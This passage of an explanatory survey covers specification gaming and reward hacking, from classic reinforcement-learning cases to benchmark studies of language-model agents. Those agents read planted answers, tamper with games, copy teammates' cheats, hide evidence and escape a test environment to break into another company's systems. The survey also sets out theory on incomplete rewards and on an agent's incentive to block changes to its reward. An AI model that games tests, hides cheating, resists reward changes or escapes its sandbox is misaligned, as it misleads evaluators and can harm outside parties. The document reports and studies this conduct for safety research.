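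Leike and colleagues object to their own test on the grounds that nothing in the agent's observations or rewards distinguishes the bucket, which is a cheat, from a clever solution such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The paper reports no repaired version of the garden, but it describes a proposal to let agents learn about the reward of a state from several sources, including while they are in other states. An agent with an independent report on the plants could notice that what it saw under the bucket didn't match the report.

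Training alone doesn't remove faults in a reward function, because an agent that exploits a fault gains reward and has no incentive to correct it. By contrast, an agent that handles unfamiliar conditions badly loses reward, so it has an incentive to become more robust.

### How much the catalogue can prove

Krakovna's list had 30 cases when it appeared in April 2018, and readers later sent in 20 more. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, publicity for the list prompted some of the new submissions. By April 2020 there were around 60 cases. The copy with 62 cases has none from after 2021. The textbook chapter on the subject in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says only that the list has "dozens" of cases. *AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts from the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the accounts are new and come first-hand from the scientists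 involved.

These numbers don't show how often specification gaming happens, because people submit cases that are surprising or funny, not runs that went as intended. Specification gaming would be fairly common, at about 6%, if the 62 cases came from 1,000 training runs, and very rare if they came from ten million, but the list doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The list may also omit many cases. Researchers who see an agent exploit a bonus will usually fix the bonus and carry on, and *AI Finds A Way* observes that they seldom write such incidents up.

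The entries also overlap. By a simple count, 14 of the 62 come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, and three of those come from a single 1994 project on evolved creatures. Some entries may not belong on the list. One describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, but notes that this may be an intended feature.

Retelling can also distort a case. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) attribute the bicycle's circles to a bonus for balancing, while Krakovna's list attributes them to a bonus for progress. A more serious example is the story of an army's neural network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of the story back to 1992 and concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on whether the network had learned the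 weather, the time of day or the way the film had been developed, and none leads to an original experiment. Most of the cases above can be traced to a named paper, but Krakovna's list also includes a comment on a web forum and several videos.

Most entries from this period concern games or simulators, so the objection that the evidence comes from toy systems is largely correct. Some exceptions involve physical hardware. In 2002 researchers reported that a program meant to configure a circuit into an oscillator had instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. More recent cases also come from systems doing useful work. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical results by having language models rewrite programs and keeping those that score best. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes reward hacks as a frequent failure in its experiments;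 in one, the system redefined the length of a list. The developers added an automatic critic that looks for known loopholes before a search begins. It caught many common ones, but new ones still often emerged during the search.

Even a selected list can show that specification gaming happens, and this one shows it for evolution, reinforcement learning and rewards learned from people, so a quirk of one algorithm is unlikely to be the cause. Nearly every case has an obvious fix once somebody has seen it, such as a penalty for riding away from the goal or a bumper on the back of the vacuum cleaner. But in most cases the designers learned of the gap only when the agent exploited it. That is a tolerable way to find errors when a boat goes round in circles, but it would be much less tolerable if the agent had gained control that its designers could not easily take back.

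Few of these early cases involve anything like power. In one, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied itself faster than its parent. Organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, so they survived and copied themselves quickly elsewhere. After the researcher randomised the inputs, organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.

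The other case is an environment by Leike and colleagues in which the agent must pass through a corridor to reach its goal, with a 50% chance of being stopped there for the rest of the episode. It can take a longer path to press a button that disables the interruption. The reward function has no term for the button or the interruption. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow, trained on the same reward, did not. Theory had predicted Rainbow's result for algorithms of its type, but the result depended on a small change to how the program recorded the agent's actions during interruptions.

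## Cases from language models and AI agents

The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners had no information about the race its designers wanted it to finish, but a language model usually has information about what its user wants and can often put it into words. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skill. The researchers had planted a log file that showed where a colleague's successful designs were stored. After seven of its own designs had failed, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's file because submitting someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, and then opened the file with its next command.

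The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found models cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, some models considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it, but often the written reasoning did not mention the cheating. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence about whether it cheated. Penalising signs of cheating in the written reasoning during training can also teach a model to hide its intentions.

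### Two cases from 2025

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had language models play chess against a much stronger program. Some of the models tampered with the game instead of playing it out. Other researchers later tested models on a version of this experiment and three other scenarios. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed these scenarios by far the most, often even when told not to, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview. Three Claude models gamed them less.

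The second case comes from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. In June 2025 it reported that leading models were gaming its tests, including RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that o3 did so in 30% of runs. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent rerun of a single task that involved optimising a training program, o3 gamed all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, but a further instruction that described more of the situation cut the number to three in ten.

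METR has since found newer agents doing the same. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after the programmer told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. METR's researchers did not yet see cause for alarm, partly because they doubted that any of the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

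The chess result is harder to interpret, because a request to beat an unbeatable opponent is ambiguous. Phan and colleagues examined this ambiguity in a later chess test, built by Goodhart Labs, in which an agent could secretly consult a chess engine. The original instructions said the test would measure the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues changed that one sentence to refer to "chess ability with other players", the share of games in which the agent consulted the engine fell from 90% to 15% for GPT-6 Astra and from 30% to zero for Claude Fable 5.1.

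Each figure rests on only 20 games, so the zero does not rule out occasional cheating. A model that cheats in one game in ten would get through 20 games without cheating about 12% of the time. But the drop for GPT-6 Astra, from 18 games to 3, is too large to be chance. Much of the behaviour in the original version was probably a response to an odd request. Palisade's models also faced an opponent they could not expect to beat, so the same doubt applies to its experiment. The three games in which GPT-6 Astra still cheated are better evidence of gaming, because the new wording is less likely to explain them.

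### The effect of reasoning training

Many recent models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before answering through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether this training makes models more likely to game specifications in other settings.

Five of the researchers' eight settings involve no programming. In one, a model handles customer service and has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measure how much more often it withholds the link from an angry customer than from a friendly one. In another, the model is a salesperson's assistant that is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In a third, the model sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing it with a better assistant.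 The researchers compare how often it hides that email with how often it hides a similar one about replacing a different product. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 gamed them the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each with one model from before the training and one from after. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of its runs before training would game between 13% and 27% after it. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% in the others. The smallest rise was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models. The rate rose by at least 56%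 in each of the other three pairs.

Part of the increase probably occurs because the models are better able to cheat in the harder settings, but that explanation is weaker for the multiple-choice settings, where a model can cheat just by picking an option. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the training had rewarded similar exploits or whether learning to reason at length was enough to cause the increase.

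The amount of reasoning a model does explains much less of its specification gaming than its training does. All six models tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning at all.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Designers can ask a language model not to cheat, which the designers of the racing boat could not do with their agent. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to avoid the relevant exploit in each setting, the rate of exploitation fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the rate fell much less in the programming settings. The researchers caution that developers will rarely know every exploit in advance, so instructions this specific would be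 hard to write for real work.

A general instruction avoids that difficulty if the model understands what counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to their tasks, and neither reminder mentioned a particular exploit. Their figures are averages over ten categories of task.

| Agent | No reminder | "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work." | "Don't cheat!" |
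|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

For GPT-6 Astra, two words achieved nearly all of what would otherwise have required a long list of prohibitions. This is an advantage over penalty terms, which cover only the events that the designer has listed. However, the same words had much less effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the method depends on both whether a model understands such requests and how it responds to them.

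A reminder might also work by making a model suspect it is being tested. Phan and colleagues found no sign that suspicion makes agents behave better. Agents cheated in 75% of the episodes in which they voiced suspicion and in 62% of the others. The comparison is confounded, because an agent that has found a planted answer has both more reason to suspect a trap and more opportunity to cheat.

Roth and colleagues told some models that another model would replace them if they lost a game, but the threat hardly changed how often they gamed the specification. The Claude and Gemini models gamed less under more pressure. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate at which they invented missing summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the programming settings.

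### Why the rates differ so much

Larger tests followed in 2026. Roth and colleagues took text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word, and added a simulated file system with planted loopholes, including a file containing the answer and a bug in the game's code. A program, rather than another language model, determined whether an agent used them. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematical proofs, client reports and board games.

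In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest.

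| Test | Models or agents | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 | GPT-5.4, 8.5% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 28.5% |
| Phan and colleagues, September 2026 | 9 | Claude Opus 5.5, 11% | Grok 4.7, 78% |
| Gray Swan, December 2026 | 20 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |

Some of the variation comes from what the researchers count as cheating. Roth and colleagues count any reading of the hidden answer, although their instructions mention the file system and don't forbid exploring it. They admit that a model might open a file out of curiosity. In *CheatBench*, finding a clue is not cheating, but following it to the answer is. Gray Swan also counts agents that overstep a boundary. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion could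 be carelessness, whereas reading a rival's answers is hard to do by accident.

The measured cheating rate also depends on the unit of counting. Roth and colleagues ran games in groups of three and counted a group as cheating if the agent cheated in any of its games. If an agent had an independent 10% chance of cheating in each game, its rate by this measure would be 27%. In practice the games were not independent, because a model that remembered cheating once almost always cheated again.

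Cheating rates also depend on whether an honest agent can succeed. In several *CheatBench* tasks it can't, although the instructions make success look possible. One task is to count the jigsaw pieces in a picture, but the checking program rejects the true count and accepts only an unrelated number stored in a planted file. Such tasks show what an agent does after repeated failure, and would probably overstate how often it cheats on tasks it can solve. Roth and colleagues found that gaming rose with difficulty for most models, for instance when they cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. Models also game tasks that are possible. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models exploiting the evaluation software on realistic tasks that asked them to make code run faster.

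An agent also has to find an exploit before it can use it. Roth and colleagues hid the answer to Wordle in a file at six levels of difficulty. They told the agent where the file was at the easiest level, and encrypted it and placed it among many decoys at the hardest. Gaming fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when they knew where it was, and never at any of the harder levels. A low rate of gaming can therefore mean that an agent did not search thoroughly. The rate also depends on the software through which a model acts. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of *CheatBench* runs with its maker's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative.

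Despite these differences, the tests agree about some models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 5.5 also did much better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in *CheatBench*. But an overall score can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every *CheatBench* run that involved reports for clients and in none that involved repairing software.

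Newer models have replaced many of those tested. The models from the 2025 cases are out of date, as are Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 from the study of reasoning training. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 replaced GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both tested in *CheatBench*, within about two months. GPT-6 Astra's 47% in *CheatBench* and its successor's 0.8% in the Gray Swan test are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different. Gray Swan gave Google's models the same test, which allows a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while the newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 18.6% and 8.0%.

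### Cheating that spreads between agents

These rates all describe agents working alone or against an opponent, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, so they had an honest alternative to cheating.

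Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents in the same team might behave alike for other reasons, so experiments that planted a cheat in the record are stronger evidence. Adding a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Luna's starting rate was high apparently because of one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

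Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats from the record. They may take the record as a sign that cheating is permitted, or they may just learn a working method from it. Both seem to contribute. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. The drop supports the first explanation, but most agents still copied a cheat they knew had been rejected, which supports the second. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, so catching a cheat is not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

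Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread from 30% of agents to 12% after three rounds. The warnings worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

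The effect has limits. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with the same kind of fault, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to other work.

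### Do more capable models game more?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a hypothesis to explain why specification gaming gets worse as models improve. They argue that a reward reduces many human wishes to a single number, so a valid proof and a convincing fake may earn the same score. A more capable model is better at finding outputs that score well, and the fake may take less work.

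Some evidence suggests that more capable models game more. Reasoning training makes models more capable and raises the rate of gaming. On matched *CheatBench* tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models, and followed fewer of the clues they found. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. But older models sometimes gamed tasks at high rates too. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the *CheatBench* tasks that involved working out where a photograph was taken.

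Other evidence suggests that more capable models do not always cheat more. Every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, but the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. In the games run by Roth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58% of games without cheating, the best record of any model, while Gemma 4 31B won 40%, the worst. Their gaming rates were almost the same, at 9.5% and 9.0%. In Gray Swan's results, the newest OpenAI models are among the most capable and cheat least.

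These findings are compatible if greater capability helps an agent find more ways to cheat, while training influences whether it uses them. AISI likewise attributes much of the variation to training methods. A more capable model can also have less need to cheat, because it can solve more problems honestly. This advantage may not last, because people tend to give better models harder work.

Even a constant rate of specification gaming would matter more as models improve, because a stronger agent can do more to reach a score. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service in a failed attempt to get into the institute's own systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.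 According to Phan and colleagues, OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

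## Why a written reward leaves out part of what is meant

A designer who has watched an agent exploit a reward function can usually add the missing term easily, but there is a general argument that another term will nearly always be missing. People care about many features of an outcome, and a written reward mentions only a few of them. An agent that maximises the reward will therefore give up unmentioned features wherever doing so gets more of the mentioned ones. Hardly anyone disputes that people care about many things, but it is less clear that a reward has to leave most of them out, and maximising an incomplete reward does harm only under certain conditions.

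### The Outcome Pump

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. It involves the Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If someone sets it to "heads" and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also make some outcomes likelier than others by giving them different chances of a reset.

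In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user gives it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from an upper window and breaks her neck.

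The user asked for their mother to be far from the building, but also wanted her alive, unburned and not traumatised, and would have accepted the death of the family dog to save her. Yudkowsky argues that the user left these wishes out because people never consider plans they would find terrible. A human rescuer would not think of blowing up the building, so "get my mother out" sounds like a complete instruction. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

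The story does not support a claim that strong, because the disaster also depends on how strongly the pump favours greater distances. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out and the gas main has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. A pump that accepts any outcome in which she is outside does not change the ratio between these chances, so a rescue is still a million times more likely than an explosion. The explosion becomes the more likely result only if the user makes the pump more than a million times as likely to accept a great distance as a short one. The essay itself allows that a genie without much power or intelligence may be safe.

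Another objection is that current language models already know that nobody wants the building to explode. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay had always been about how much information has to go into an AI's goals, not about what an AI could predict or understand. A model's knowledge of human values affects its behaviour only if something in its training or instructions makes it act on that knowledge. Such knowledge did not stop the models that described an action as cheating and then took it.

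### Listing what an agent should leave alone

Early AI researchers met a similar difficulty when they described actions as logical rules. A rule for moving a box has to state where the box ends up, but a program also needs to know that the walls keep their colour and the lamp stays on. The difficulty of specifying everything an action does not change is called the frame problem. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare it with writing a reward that discourages side effects in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, since the designer has to consider every aspect of the environment the agent should not affect. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli give the example of a factory robot in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Rewarding the robot for each item it assembles is easy, but its designers also want it not to spill the paint, break the conveyor belt or injure the workers.

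This problem differs from the frame problem, which concerns prediction. An agent with a good model of its surroundings can foresee that its path will knock over a vase, but it has no reason to go round the vase if the reward is the same either way. Better prediction may make matters worse, because it helps the agent find shortcuts. The designer also can't forbid all changes, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. A flat penalty for irreversible actions would penalise breaking an egg as much as setting fire to the kitchen.

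A reward learned from people's judgements can penalise broken vases even if nobody has listed them. But Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* that such a reward reflects human values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators provided. This limitation is less serious the better the model generalises from those scenarios to new ones.

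Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to calculate how much a reward would have to contain. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes and an agent that knows its environment and maximises the reward perfectly. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which they set no higher than the value of an agent that knows nothing and acts accordingly. To stay above the threshold, the written reward must carry at least this many bits of information about the true one:

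bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here v is slightly above the average true value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward, and D measures how far apart V and v are. A capable agent has some chance of being able to bring about each outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so the reward has to cover enough good outcomes for at least one to be within reach.

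With V at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive only if good outcomes are far rarer than these figures imply, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. They suggest that describing a single outcome for an agent that runs a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

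The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a broken vase is bad reveals nothing about a broken window. Real preferences are not independent in this way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group have the same value. They expect the bound to remain very large, but that depends on how broad the groups are, because an agent can reach a broad group more easily than one exact course of events. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to think that outcome-based rewards might need a great deal of information, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how much.

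### What happens to the omitted features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward does harm. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each. All the features compete for limited resources, but the reward counts only some of them.

Suppose a company has 10 computers. The server agent runs its jobs on *a* of them, and other departments use *b*. The true value to the company is √a + √b, so each extra computer on either side adds less value than the one before. The reward counts only *a*. At the start, each side has four computers and two are idle.

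| Agent's computers (a) | Other departments' computers (b) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The agent first takes the idle computers, which harms no one, and true value rises from 4 to 4.45. After that, it can gain only by taking computers from other departments. The reward keeps rising at the same rate, but true value falls, slowly at first and then quickly. Taking the last computer lowers true value by 0.84. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the reward worked well.

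Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any number of features, if an agent maximising the reward settles on a final state, every feature that the reward omits will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature that the reward includes, and earn more reward.

Reaching the lowest level is not always harmful. If the true value were a + b, the agent's takeover of all 10 computers would raise it from 8 to 10. The main theorem therefore gives two conditions under which the final result is worse than any chosen level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns ensure this, given some technical assumptions about how value and costs add up. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

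The table satisfies these conditions only in part. True value has diminishing returns, but it cannot fall below 3.16 because *b* cannot fall below zero. If the company's true value were log a + log b instead, it would fall without limit as *b* approached zero. A higher floor would limit the loss. If other departments were guaranteed two computers, the agent would stop at (8, 2), where the company is still better off than at the start. But the designer has to name a feature to guarantee a minimum for it, and nobody had thought of this one.

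Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends articles or videos. The designers care about four features: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. The sum of the squares of the four scores cannot exceed 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with each feature scoring 5. A system that maximises the sum of only two features scores about 7.07 on each and 0 on the others, for a total of 14.1. Whichever two features are chosen, true value ends below its starting level.

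The theorem concerns a reward that never changes. In the example, a designer who checked at (6, 4) would find that one more computer was worth about 0.25 to the other departments and 0.20 to the agent's jobs. Rewarding *b* for a while would move the company towards the best division, five each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions can guarantee improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check. If the agent also holds every other feature constant at each stage, which is the idea behind impact measures, the process reaches the best possible result. However, people must remain able to change the reward. An agent that earns points for *a* would lose out if they switched to *b*, so it has a reason to prevent the switch if it can.

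An agent can also do less harm if it optimises its reward less strongly. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information about the true one can be useful if the agent optimises it weakly enough. Another theorem shows that an incomplete reward is rarely safe to maximise without such a limit.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even a designer who knows exactly what the agent should do may be unable to express it as a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, not on the history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no such function. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid may go left, right, up or down, as long as it always goes in the same direction. Four policies are therefore acceptable, one for each direction. If the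 state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward function ranks these four above every other policy.

A smaller example shows why. An agent goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and must press one button per visit. The designer wants it to use a different colour in each room and doesn't mind which goes where. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each button:

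| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward for visiting both rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Red in room 1, blue in room 2 | Yes | r₁ + b₂ |
| Blue in room 1, red in room 2 | Yes | b₁ + r₂ |
| Red in both | No | r₁ + r₂ |
| Blue in both | No | b₁ + b₂ |

The rewards of the two acceptable policies add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the rewards for a given room by the same factor under every policy.

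The usual remedy is to add memory to the state. If the state records the last button the agent pressed, the designer can reward a change of colour. Often the designer can also settle for one acceptable policy and reward only that. These remedies make the result less serious than it first sounds, but the designer still has to know which parts of the history matter.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function for a task in a known environment or reports that none exists. In almost every setting they tried with small random environments, some of the randomly chosen tasks had no suitable reward function. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, even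 if one exists for each possible environment.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. The company's wish that its staff can always take a machine away from the server agent is a modal requirement.

### Incomplete contracts

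Employers have a similar problem with people. An ideal contract would state what a worker should do and earn in every possible situation, but economists have long recognised that nobody can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that rewards are incomplete for similar reasons. The parties to a contract cannot foresee everything, careful drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Reward designers likewise overlook situations, run out of engineering time, want things that no known method can turn into a reward, and plan to revise what they have written.

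Contract theory describes a similar problem. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on teaching creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can then work better than a bonus. By analogy, a designer who cannot reward an important feature may get better results by weakening the reward for one that is easy to measure.

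Incomplete contracts nevertheless work well enough for most business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts and social norms add an implied term, and someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same written reward has no implied terms, so it goes straight ahead and hits the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI agents will need a way to consult such outside norms. They do not propose writing the norms into the agent, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

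To fill a gap as the worker does, an agent has to work out the implied term and have a reason to honour it. Language models are already good at working out implied terms in familiar settings. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models' accuracy fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed an unusual term, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts normally contain.

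Language models do much worse with norms they have never seen. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a group that shared its answers to exam questions only with agents that followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Agents that broke the rule got "No response." An agent with only a memory of past exchanges mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a leading model. Extra software for inferring norms helped, but the agents then also copied pointless habits that the group did not enforce. Wynn and colleagues invented arbitrary rules so that the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The result therefore raises more concern about local customs, such as one company's unwritten policy on who may rent computers, than about familiar norms such as not breaking vases.

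An agent that knows a contract's terms may still break them. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had language-model agents negotiate contracts and then carry them out, and found that they broke the contracts when it suited them. It concludes that an economy of such agents will need real institutional incentives. A fine or a lost job deters workers because they care about money and reputation. A reward-maximising agent responds to sanctions only if they reduce its reward, so the designer has to make sure they do. An agent with enough control over its situation could also avoid the sanctions.

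### The written reward as evidence

The main reply to the whole argument is that an agent doesn't have to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. In its example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer tests it on maps with dirt and grass, and never thinks of lava. If the robot takes its reward literally and later meets lava, it drives through it when that is the shorter way.

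The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. If the true reward is r, the probability that the designer writes r̃ is proportional to

exp(β × V)

where V is the true value, according to r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in that environment. The number β expresses how skilled the designer is. The agent starts with a prior probability for each possible true reward and uses Bayes' rule to update it in the light of what the designer wrote.

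Two possible true rewards might differ only over lava, with no penalty under one and a 100-point penalty under the other. The test maps contained no lava, so the written reward would have worked equally well under either, and the agent's probabilities for them do not change. The maps did contain grass, and a designer who wanted the agent on the grass is unlikely to have written a reward that kept it off. The agent can therefore be fairly sure that it should avoid grass, but it remains unsure about lava.

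The agent also has to be cautious. Suppose that crossing the lava saves five steps, each worth a point, but that the agent assigns a 1% probability to a reward under which crossing loses 95 points overall. Its expected gain from crossing is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 95 = 4 points, so it crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the agent judge each plan by its worst result under a sample of plausible rewards. The worst result of crossing is a loss of 95 points, so the agent goes round.

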